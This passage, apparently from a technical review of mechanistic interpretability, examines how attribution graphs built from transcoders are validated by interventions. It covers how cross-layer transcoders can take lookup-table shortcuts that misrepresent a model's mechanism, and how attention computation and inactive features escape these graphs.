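Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation, though a limited one. They compare the replacement model to a model organism in biology, which scientists study to draw conclusions about another species. Measuring the effects in the original model reduces the dependence on the replacement model, because a replacement that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that do not appear. Some dependence remains because the features that researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder.

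Their assessment seems right. If the original model represents Texas as one direction and the transcoder splits it into five features, changing all five together will work just as well, so the intervention's success does not show that the original has five separate units. But Šekrst and Geld overstate the check when they write that it would have refuted an incorrect explanation. An explanation based on a lookup could be wrong and still pass the check if the California features worked by association.

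### Testing many features at once

Successful case studies cannot show how often graphs are right. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from the successes. Broader tests change many features and compare the effects with the graph's numerical predictions.

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much the original model's predictions changed. A feature's influence, which counts all its paths to the output, predicted the change better than its direct edges to the output did. Both were better predictors than the feature's activation alone.

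They also compared each feature's influence on later features with the effect of removing it, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.72. This measure compares rankings: it is 1 when two lists have the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. The graph therefore ranks the effects fairly well, but the correlation shows little about their size. Influences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would correlate perfectly with effects of 0.001, 0.002 and 5. The researchers also took the absolute value of each effect, so a feature that excited another when it should have inhibited it would not have lowered the score. Each intervention covered three layers, so some of the agreement probably came from direct effects that the procedure almost guarantees.

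In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, with attention frozen in both, and measured how far each model's activations moved from their unperturbed values. They tried changes along random directions, changes along features' encoder vectors, and changes to the activity of earlier features. They consider the last kind the most realistic, because the original may hardly use a random direction and the replacement model is especially sensitive to encoder vectors.

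One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These figures fit together. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them, divided by the squared length of either, is

$$1 + 1 - 2(0.8) = 0.4$$

The averages are therefore what we would expect if the responses were about the right size but pointed partly in the wrong direction.

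The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The direction gradually became less accurate, while the size could be far off, perhaps because the local replacement model freezes its normalization factors. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and worse on size, even though they reconstruct MLP outputs better. Long paths in a graph therefore need more independent testing than short ones.

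Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test on their 86 graphs of the image generator FLUX.1. In each graph, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, removed each one from the original model at a single position, and measured the change in the other 29. They left the rest of the model unmodified, so attention could change in response.

| | Mean Spearman correlation | Range across graphs |
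|---|---|---|
| Image targets (51 graphs) | 0.68 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| Text targets (35 graphs) | 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.73 |

The median correlations for two other image generators were 0.64 and 0.57, broadly similar to the language model's 0.72, although the tests differ in detail. The graphs predicted the strongest effects best. Among weaker connections, pairs with about the same predicted influence could differ tenfold or more in their actual effects. Although the targets came from case studies, Mazur and colleagues did not handpick the pairs within each graph. The wide ranges are a reason to test each graph individually instead of relying on the average.

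### Interventions that change which features are active

Removing a feature can switch later features on or off, as Li found in autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active. An attribution graph includes only the features that were active before the intervention, so it misses any that switch on. Li measured how much this matters by predicting the change in the next layer's features in two ways. The standard method assumes that the same features stay active. The "margin graph" adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including those of inactive features, and then selects the highest-scoring features again.

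The table gives the median errors for two pairs of autoencoders on small Pythia language models. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and predicting no change would give an error of 1.

| Autoencoder and method | Feature removed | Feature halved | Feature reduced by 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number active, standard | 0.739 | 0.702 | 0.017 |
| Fixed number active, margin graph | 0.121 | 0.042 | 0.010 |
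| No cutoff above zero, standard | 0.075 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| No cutoff above zero, margin graph | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

The standard method predicted the effect of reducing the feature by 10 percent very accurately but missed most of the effect of removing it. Li calculated both predictions from the slopes of the original model's layer, so a substitute with the wrong mechanism cannot have caused the failure.

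Two controls support Li's explanation. The first kept every feature's predicted score but compared it with the old cutoff instead of selecting again. Its error, pooled over the three strengths, was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph, so most of the improvement came from selecting again. The second control was the autoencoder with no cutoff above zero, where a feature that switches on starts from zero instead of jumping. The standard method worked well there. Li also fixed the autoencoders, strengths and success criteria before evaluating any predictions.

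The margin graph did slightly worse than the standard method when Li removed all 16 active features at once. Its advantage also did not carry over to the model's output on the verb task described earlier, where the features that switched on accounted for only 8 percent of the change. Li did not test transcoders, but the results are a good reason to check a graph's predictions for both features and outputs, since accuracy on one does not guarantee accuracy on the other.

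### How a test can be too easy

Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as "very coarse." They usually perturb whole supernodes, check whether the effects go in the right direction, and use the layer range with the largest effect. Each of these choices makes it easier for a graph to pass validation.

The researchers also choose the strength of the intervention by trial. To change the model's answer, they often have to set features to negative multiples of their normal activity. In the acronym example, inhibiting "say _A" at a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, but a factor of −5, which changes the feature's activity six times as much as removing it would, had a noticeable effect. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism and that the extra strength compensates for the rest. But a large change can also put the model into states that never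 occur in normal use, where its answer may change for unrelated reasons. Mazur and colleagues used factors as extreme as −80. On the prompt "a blue strawberry on a white plate," suppressing the features they had picked from the graph destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images.

Choosing the best layer range gives a graph's prediction several chances to pass. If an irrelevant feature had an independent 20 percent chance of seeming to work at each range, its chance of seeming to work at one or more of five ranges would be $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67 percent. Real ranges overlap, so the increase would be smaller. A fair comparison would also choose the best of the same number of ranges for each control feature.

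A prediction that gives only the direction of a change has about an even chance of being right by luck. The addition problem 36 + 59 shows why a more specific prediction is useful. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91. A test of only whether the last digit changed would have counted both results as successes.

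A weak comparison can also make a graph look better than it is. FLUX.1 tends to draw some objects in red even when the prompt asks for another color. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three others picked from its graph, and the share of images with the requested color rose from 36.2 to 82.1 percent. When they instead picked three features that were often active at the same time as the red one, the share was 76.7 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The improvement over the unmodified model is therefore weak evidence for the graph's particular connections. The graph did seem to help with precision, since suppressing its set of features destroyed the object in 13.8 percent of images, compared with 21.7 percent for the set chosen without it.

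### A stricter protocol

Existing experiments already include many of the parts of a stricter test, and researchers could combine them:

1. Fix the features, groups and labels using one set of prompts, and reserve other prompts for the test.
2. Make the planned change in the local replacement model and record the predicted direction and size of each effect. Include features that should stay the same.
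3. Fix the layer range in advance. Test a small reduction, full removal and any stronger factor, and report all of them.
4. Repeat the intervention with control features, allowing them the same search over ranges and strengths.
5. Have someone who does not know which features were changed judge any output that requires judgment.
6. Score only effects that the patching procedure does not guarantee, and report every test, including the failures.

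The control features in step 4 should be active at the same position and layer as the features being tested. Most transcoder features are inactive on any given prompt, and multiplying an activation of zero by −5 does nothing, so controls chosen at random from the whole dictionary would make almost any graph look good. Researchers should also scale the control features so that the vectors added to the MLP outputs have the same length as those in the main test.

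Mazur and colleagues used a related control for features that represent reflections in water and mirrors. They suppressed two features from the same layer with about 1 percent of the main feature's attribution, and all 85 images stayed unchanged. This suggests that an arbitrary intervention at that strength does not remove reflections. However, a feature can have low attribution because its activation is low, and suppressing it by the same factor then makes a smaller change. Matching the lengths of the changes would rule this out.

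For the Dallas prompt, researchers might remove the Texas features, then separately remove each of 99 matched sets of random features. If removing the Texas set lowers the logit for "Austin" more than removing any other set, the chance of that result would be 1 in 100 if the Texas set were no different from a random one. Researchers can also use position as a control. In a study of how Haiku plans rhymes, Lindsey and colleagues applied the same change at different tokens of a poem. The change affected the final word only when applied at the line break, where the planning features appeared in the graph.

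A failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one. The original model may lack the predicted path, or it may have the path along with a second mechanism, missing from the graph, that compensates when researchers disturb the first. Measuring the intermediate features can help distinguish these cases. Suppose the predicted path runs from feature A through B to C. If A and B fall as predicted but C does not, the mismatch is in the step from B to C. Researchers can then change B directly while holding the other known inputs to C at their original values.

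## When the substitute gives the same answers by a different mechanism

A small reconstruction error does not show that a transcoder computes its output the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder could reach zero error on its training text and still learn a different function, which would give wrong outputs on unusual inputs. Two toy experiments show how this can happen. In both, the researchers specified the original network, so they knew exactly what it computed.

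### A feature for an input the model never memorized

The original model in Olah's experiment takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. A single layer can do this exactly, with two neurons for each number:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For an input of −0.7, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. Each neuron reads one number and writes to one output, so no number affects another's result.

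In the training lists, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on them recovered the two neurons per number almost exactly. Olah then made about 5 percent of the training examples identical. The repeated list, $p$, had a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an additional feature, which contributes

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

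to the output. This "datapoint feature" detects $p$ and writes out $p$. Nothing in the original model treats $p$ as special. The ordinary features for the first three numbers also changed, so that they no longer activate on $p$.

The sparsity penalty favors this solution. With the tanh penalty described earlier and $c$ set to 4, three ordinary features would each add almost 1 to the penalty on $p$, while the datapoint feature replaces all three and adds only about 1. To stay inactive on $p$, the ordinary features have to read numbers other than their own, which makes them less accurate on some other lists, but the lower penalty can outweigh this if $p$ appears often enough. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether datapoint features formed.

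Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2. On $p$, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, so its output is exactly right. If we lower the second input to 0.5, the original's first three outputs become 1, 0.5 and 1. The datapoint feature's activation falls to 0.5, and if the ordinary features stay inactive, the transcoder's outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. An attribution graph for $p$ would have no error, but it would trace each of the three outputs to all three inputs.

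### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The difference is visible in the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each output changes as each input changes. At $p$, the Jacobians for the first three numbers are

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

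Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices to the training loss. Here the sum is 6, because six entries differ by 1. Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would be extremely expensive, so the training procedure multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and compares the results:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\, v \rVert^2$$

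On average this equals the full sum, up to a constant. Adding it to the loss removed the datapoint feature, but the ordinary features for the first three numbers were still slightly misaligned.

Olah presents this as an imperfect solution. Training could exploit the new term by producing features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to a penalty on total activity, but they change the slopes a lot. The tanh penalty makes this harder because it is closer to counting active features. Matching the original's Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable if the original uses superposition. When one active feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones left over from the neurons' other roles. Copying the weak ones would clutter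 the explanation.

Mismatched slopes are a concern in real language models too. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace in the 18-layer model. The match appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew, even though reconstruction error improves with size. Part of the mismatch is unavoidable, because a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that the remaining match comes mainly from features that closely copy single neurons.

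### Two steps rewritten as one

Olah's example involves a single layer. Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent how many steps a computation takes, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

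$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The second layer has one neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is active only when the two values in each pair differ.

| Inputs | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
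| Only a and b differ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only c and d differ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither pair differs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both kinds reconstructed every layer's output perfectly. In the per-layer version, the second layer's features read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the original does. In the cross-layer version, no second-layer feature was ever active, and eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the correct outputs for both layers directly. The other four detected pairs whose two inputs matched and cancelled the corresponding outputs.

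An attribution graph built from this transcoder would show $i$ coming directly from the inputs, with no error. But in the original network, only the second-layer neuron writes $i$, and removing that neuron or cutting the connection between the layers breaks the computation.

The training loss favors this shortcut because an already active feature can write to another layer with little increase in the sparsity penalty. The penalty depends on the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the concatenated length is $\sqrt{9}$, or 3, whereas nine separate features would have a total length of 9. The tanh function in the penalty levels off, which widens the gap to roughly 1 versus 9. A TopK transcoder limits only the number of active features, so extra decoders add no penalty.

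The penalty applies only to the features active on each input, so it does not necessarily discourage a lookup table, which usually needs more features than a computation in steps. A large dictionary can hold many entries that are rarely active. Penalizing each layer's decoder separately would remove the advantage that the penalty gives to cross-layer writing. The researchers considered this the most promising fix but had not tried it. Someone who tried it on Qwen-3 replied that it made little difference to how activity was distributed across layers.

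### Signs of the same problem in language models

If cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts in real models, their early layers should do a disproportionate share of the computation. A cross-layer transcoder trained on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer, often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features per layer, trained jointly on the same data, had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

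In attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B built with per-layer transcoders, the cumulative share of positive edge weight coming from features grew steadily through the layers. When the graphs were built with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of that weight came from features in the first two layers. Different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so other differences in training may account for some of the gap. Not all cross-layer transcoders concentrate their activity early, either. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues describes the number of active features generally rising through the layers and then dropping sharply in the last few.

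The clearest disagreement is over the MIT License, a standard software license that appears in a very large number of code files. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or," Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100 percent probability. In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of the word "sell," and another recognizes lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Here, general knowledge of grammar accounts for much of the prediction, and memorization adds a correction. In the cross-layer graph, the "sell" feature connects mostly to features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are active on almost everything, which looks like pure memorization.

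The researchers tested the verb-list features on other text. The features were active in the expected place on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists, and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell." It also shifted the predictions toward "-ing" forms in a made-up license, which the model cannot have memorized. They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph.

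These results are good evidence that the original model has a general mechanism for choosing the verb form, but weaker evidence that this mechanism normally produces "sell" in the MIT License. A strong enough push toward participles could change the answer even if the model usually relies on memory. The researchers accept that the cross-layer graph could be right here and that the per-layer transcoders could have added spurious intermediate steps. Olah's experiment suggests that training on text that repeats the license many times rewards a transcoder for memorizing it, whether or not the model does. Where the model has memorized a passage, a datapoint feature is the correct description.

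### Whether a hidden difference matters

When the work appeared online, one commenter suggested running the Boolean network on inputs other than 1 and −1, where the original and the substitute might disagree. The commenter thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, liked the test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly and still work differently, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

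The Boolean function itself shows how far such agreement can extend. A simplified one-step version needs four units, one for each true combination. For $a = c = 1$ and $b = d = -1$, the unit is

$$\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

and the other three are the same except for the signs. The sum of the four equals the original's $i$ on the 16 training inputs and on every other input between −1 and 1. The two diverge outside that range. With $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the original gives 1 and the one-step version gives 0. Someone who tested thousands of inputs within the range would have found no difference.

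Nobody can test every input in advance, and an account of the mechanism is supposed to justify predictions about the untested ones. The commenter's standard is reasonable for someone who cares only about a model's outputs, but the mechanism also matters to anyone who plans to monitor or modify the model. An engineer who trusted the cross-layer graph would expect the second layer to be idle and might remove it, which would break the network on ordinary inputs.

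### Merged chains and lost geometry

Some differences are less serious because the substitute describes roughly the same process at another level of detail. In the capital-city analogy described earlier, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder hid a chain in which Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. Merging these steps has a practical advantage, because if a per-layer transcoder lacks one link in a long chain, the analyst cannot trace the path further back.

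A single feature can fairly represent several layers if they only strengthen the same direction in the residual stream, as when Copenhagen strengthens Copenhagen. But if one layer writes in a different direction and a later layer transforms the result, merging them hides a step. Copenhagen activating Denmark, which then strengthens Copenhagen, looks more like this second case.

Arithmetic is another example. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the cross-layer transcoder found lookup-table features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that these models represent numbers on a kind of helix. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, and four pairs of coordinates trace circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models add two numbers by combining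 their rotations, as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so a final 6 is at 216 degrees and a final 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees and represents a final 5.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this in GPT-J by giving the model an addition problem with a different first number, then replacing the activation at that number with the one from the intended problem. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the intended answer by 8.34. Using only the nine-coordinate helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for nine coordinates chosen by a standard statistical method and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. The helix therefore carries most of what GPT-J uses for addition. It did worse than the statistical baseline on three of five other tasks, so the models' representation of numbers probably has additional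 structure.

Lindsey and colleagues' joint report describes transcoders as "shattering" this kind of geometry, because their training rewards preserving information but not the arrangement of points in space. A table for adding final digits needs 55 entries, even ignoring the order of the numbers, while the circle needs one rule. If the network uses the circle, rotating the representation of one number by 36 degrees should raise the last digit of the answer by one, whatever the other number is, whereas a table gives no reason to expect a single change to work for every pair.

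Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix in models other than Haiku, so their result does not show that the lookup account of Haiku is false. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary. They also found important features for numbers with particular opening digits, which the circles do not describe. A study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread of how a language model decides where to break lines supports the idea that both descriptions can hold at once. The model represents character counts along curves, and discrete features together cover each curve, each marking an approximate position on it.

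A similar tendency toward special cases appears in a simpler task. Earlier research on GPT-2 identified neurons that help complete phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" by promoting years after the starting year and suppressing earlier ones. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on the same model in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* and found relevant features, but some were much narrower than the neurons. One affected the answer only when the starting year ended in 11, and another only for endings from 6 to 14. Goodfire selected all the features from the 1711 prompt alone and suggests that using many prompts might give a cleaner picture.

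### How much room there is to diverge

A transcoder has to match every MLP layer's output using only one nonlinear step, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the original model's. Olah points out that two sorting algorithms forced to have the same memory contents after every operation would probably have to be the same algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues hope that this constraint, together with training on varied text, keeps their transcoders reasonably faithful.

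Matching each layer's output constrains the mechanism of a cross-layer transcoder less than that of a per-layer transcoder. The Boolean substitute matched both layers perfectly and still skipped a step, because its first-layer features could write the second layer's output without using the first layer's results. A per-layer transcoder has to compute each layer's output from that layer's own input, which already contains what earlier layers wrote. It can still use a different mechanism from the original within a layer, as the datapoint feature did.

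Shortcuts also grow quickly with the size of the problem. A lookup table needs only four entries for the true cases with two pairs of inputs, but 1,024 with ten pairs, where the two-step network needs 21 neurons. The researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible in realistic settings, which would push a transcoder toward the real intermediate steps. There is also direct evidence that imitating a layer's function helps. *Sparse Transformer* reports that transcoders recovered a model's real units better than autoencoders did, and this advantage held at other levels of sparsity and in other training variants. A transcoder therefore seems unlikely to depart from the original mechanism everywhere, but analysts should expect local shortcuts, especially on text that occurs often and in computations with few possible inputs.

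### Checking for a different mechanism

Comparing graphs from per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same prompt is a good way to find suspicious cases, as with the MIT License. Agreement between the graphs is less informative than disagreement, because both kinds of transcoder have similar training data and sparsity penalties and could memorize the same repeated passage.

Analysts can also count the active features at each layer. A layer with almost no active features is suspicious if removing its MLP changes the output. Uneven counts alone are weak evidence, since some layers may do less than others.

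If an analyst suspects that layer A computes something that layer B then transforms, the most direct check is to remove layer A's contribution from what layer B reads while leaving it in place for the rest of the model. The behavior should fail if layer B needs the intermediate result, and mostly survive if the two layers only strengthen the same feature. In the Boolean network, hiding $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ from the second layer makes $i$ equal to $\text{ReLU}(-1)$, or 0, on every input, so the network gets all four true cases wrong. The cross-layer graph would have predicted no change. The test is harder in a language model, because the analyst first has to find the direction in which layer A writes the intermediate result, and a transcoder that skipped the step has no feature for it.

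## Omissions that no error node records: attention patterns and inactive features

An attribution graph could miss the step that decides the answer even if every transcoder worked by the same steps as the layer it replaces. Error nodes record only the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder failed to predict. The graph leaves out how the model's attention patterns were computed and which features stayed inactive, and neither omission lowers the replacement score or the completeness score.

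### What frozen attention hides

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally." *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) revisits an earlier graph for this prompt. The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to the output "Sally." The edge is correct, because attention did copy the name from there. But attention could have copied from any earlier token, and the graph doesn't show why it copied from that one. The model presumably chose "Sally" because it came after "Aunt" the first time. This kind of repetition is called induction, and researchers had already explained it in two-layer transformers by other methods.

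The same problem is starker in a multiple-choice question. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B." The graph traces this answer to the letter "B" in the list of options. A model that picked an option at random and copied its letter would produce much the same graph.

The local replacement model reuses the attention patterns recorded from the original network, so no error node shows that the graph omits how those patterns were computed. Mazur and colleagues include an explicit error term for attention in their image-model graphs, but it contains only numerical discrepancies because their software also reuses the original's stored attention probabilities.

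### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues fill part of the gap by explaining the scores from which a head computes its attention pattern. The query position is the one receiving information, and the key position is one it might come from. If their residual streams are $x_q$ and $x_k$, the head's score for the pair is

$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to that head. A sparse autoencoder splits each residual stream into features, a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

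$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{terms containing a bias or an error}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the query position, $b_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the key position, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions. The terms sum exactly to the score, so an analyst can sort them by size to see which feature pairs made the head attend.

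The analyst also needs to know which attention heads carry a given edge, but the number of possible routes through heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighboring layers. They also tried replacing attention layers with transcoder-like units, and adding autoencoders on the attention outputs. In both designs, errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. However, in the design they chose, edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

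For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method revealed two steps missing from the attribution graph. First, some heads moved information from "Aunt" to "Sally," which activated a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. Then, at the second "Aunt," other heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the input to the second group's attention scores, without changing the information those heads copied. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

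The researchers had to change roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to get this result. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending, which an experiment with frozen attention cannot show.

In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to option B because "correct answer" features were active there. Weakening these features on B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. But when the researchers tried to trace how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. That step remained unexplained, although the graph now recorded the omission, which is an improvement.

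Sometimes the edges explain almost nothing about the answer. Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the color is red. In both cases, features on the word "banana" activate a later feature that represents whether the statement is correct, and the "banana" features don't explain why the answers differ. The answers differ because different heads carry the edge, with one set attending to "banana" when the color fits and another when it does not. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to these heads' attention scores, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No." They found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model first recalls the color of a banana and then compares it with the one in the question.

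An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so errors in the two compound. If features supplied 80 percent of what a head reads at each position, pairs of features would supply only 64 percent of the score, and terms involving at least one error would supply the other 36 percent.

The attention pattern consists of weights, which a head computes by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, so each position's weight depends on every position's score. With scores of 3 and 1, two positions get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the second score rises to 3, each gets 0.5, although nothing about the first position has changed. An analyst who looks only at the first position's feature pairs would miss the reason it lost nearly half its weight. Kamath and colleagues calculate the terms for every position, but they still have to find the important competing and inhibitory effects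 by hand.

### Replacing attention with sparse units

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Its substitute for attention, introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), is called Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. It has thousands of very small attention heads, only a few of which are active at each position. Each unit has its own attention pattern and reads a single number from every position it attends to. Its activation at position $i$ is

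$$z_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\,(w_V^{\top} x_j)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight the unit gives to position $j$ and $w_V$ is the direction it reads. The unit then writes along one fixed direction, like a transcoder feature. Because the activation is a sum over positions, an analyst can see how much each one contributed.

The team first combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer language model and obtained a clear graph of induction, but the model was too limited to show more interesting behavior. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same combination to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays at grandmaster level even without searching ahead. Three chess players rated how consistently each unit responded to one kind of situation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.15 for transcoder features, 3.73 for Lorsa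 units and 2.05 for the original MLP neurons. The raters did not see which squares the Lorsa units attended to, which probably lowered those units' scores.

In one position, White can checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the model gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture. The analysis attributed the low probability to too much weight on defensive concerns about the pawn on g2. The mate depends on White's bishop on d3, and the analysis also found attention units carrying information about the squares the bishop controls. With frozen attention, the movement of this information between squares would have appeared only as unexplained edges.

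Lin and colleagues measure their edges by removing a feature from the original model and letting the rest run normally, so attention can change in response. Using the original model matters because a Lorsa unit learns its own attention pattern. It can match the output of the original heads while computing attention differently, just as a transcoder can match an MLP's output by a different mechanism.

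Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers graphs of the language model Qwen3-1.7B, built from what OpenMOSS calls complete replacement models. Lorsa units appear as nodes next to the transcoder features, and the interface lists the pairs of features that made each unit attend from one position to another.

"Complete" here means that the substitute covers both kinds of layer, not that it is free of error. Frozen attention matches the original exactly, whereas Lorsa approximates it and so adds its own reconstruction error. In the chess model, the replacement layers explained more than 60 percent of the variance in the outputs they replaced, and Lorsa did worst in the middle layers.

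Counting this error can lower a graph's score even when the graph explains more. Suppose a graph with frozen attention has a replacement score of 0.8, and every path in it crosses between positions once. If Lorsa units then account for 70 percent of what passes through each crossing, the score falls to 0.56, because the other 30 percent, which the first graph treated as given, now counts as error.

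### Retraining the model to attend sparsely

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) change the model instead of the explanation. They give every attention connection between two positions a gate that either lets information through or blocks it. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction loss near its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44 percent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

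So few connections remain that finding out what carries each edge becomes practical. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2, with replacement scores above 0.8, and compared ten graphs. Accounting for 90 percent of an edge's attribution took 16.1 times fewer connections and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. The calculation took minutes per graph instead of hours.

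On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is," five heads in the sparse model carried 80 percent of the attribution from the "large" features to the answer "small," whereas the original model needed more than forty heads to carry the same share. The researchers could then trace which features made a head attend. Features for the quotation marks mainly determined the query, and features for "opposite" and "large" determined the key.

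This method introduces no reconstruction error for attention, because the sparse model's attention runs exactly as trained. But the sparse model is not the original GPT-2. When Draye and colleagues ranked the heads by importance on two tasks, only 40 to 50 percent of the top heads were the same in both models. Individual connections overlapped by 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. The researchers expected this, since they wanted training to reorganize the computation. The graphs describe the sparse model, which is enough for someone who intends to use it, but someone who wants to explain the original GPT-2 can treat them only as suggestions about what to look for.

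### Features that matter because they are inactive

Attribution graphs show only active features, but a feature can also affect the answer by being switched off. Anthropic's researchers found an example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays and then asked the same about "Michael Batkin," a name unfamiliar to the model. Haiku answered "Basketball" to the first question and responded to the second with an apology.

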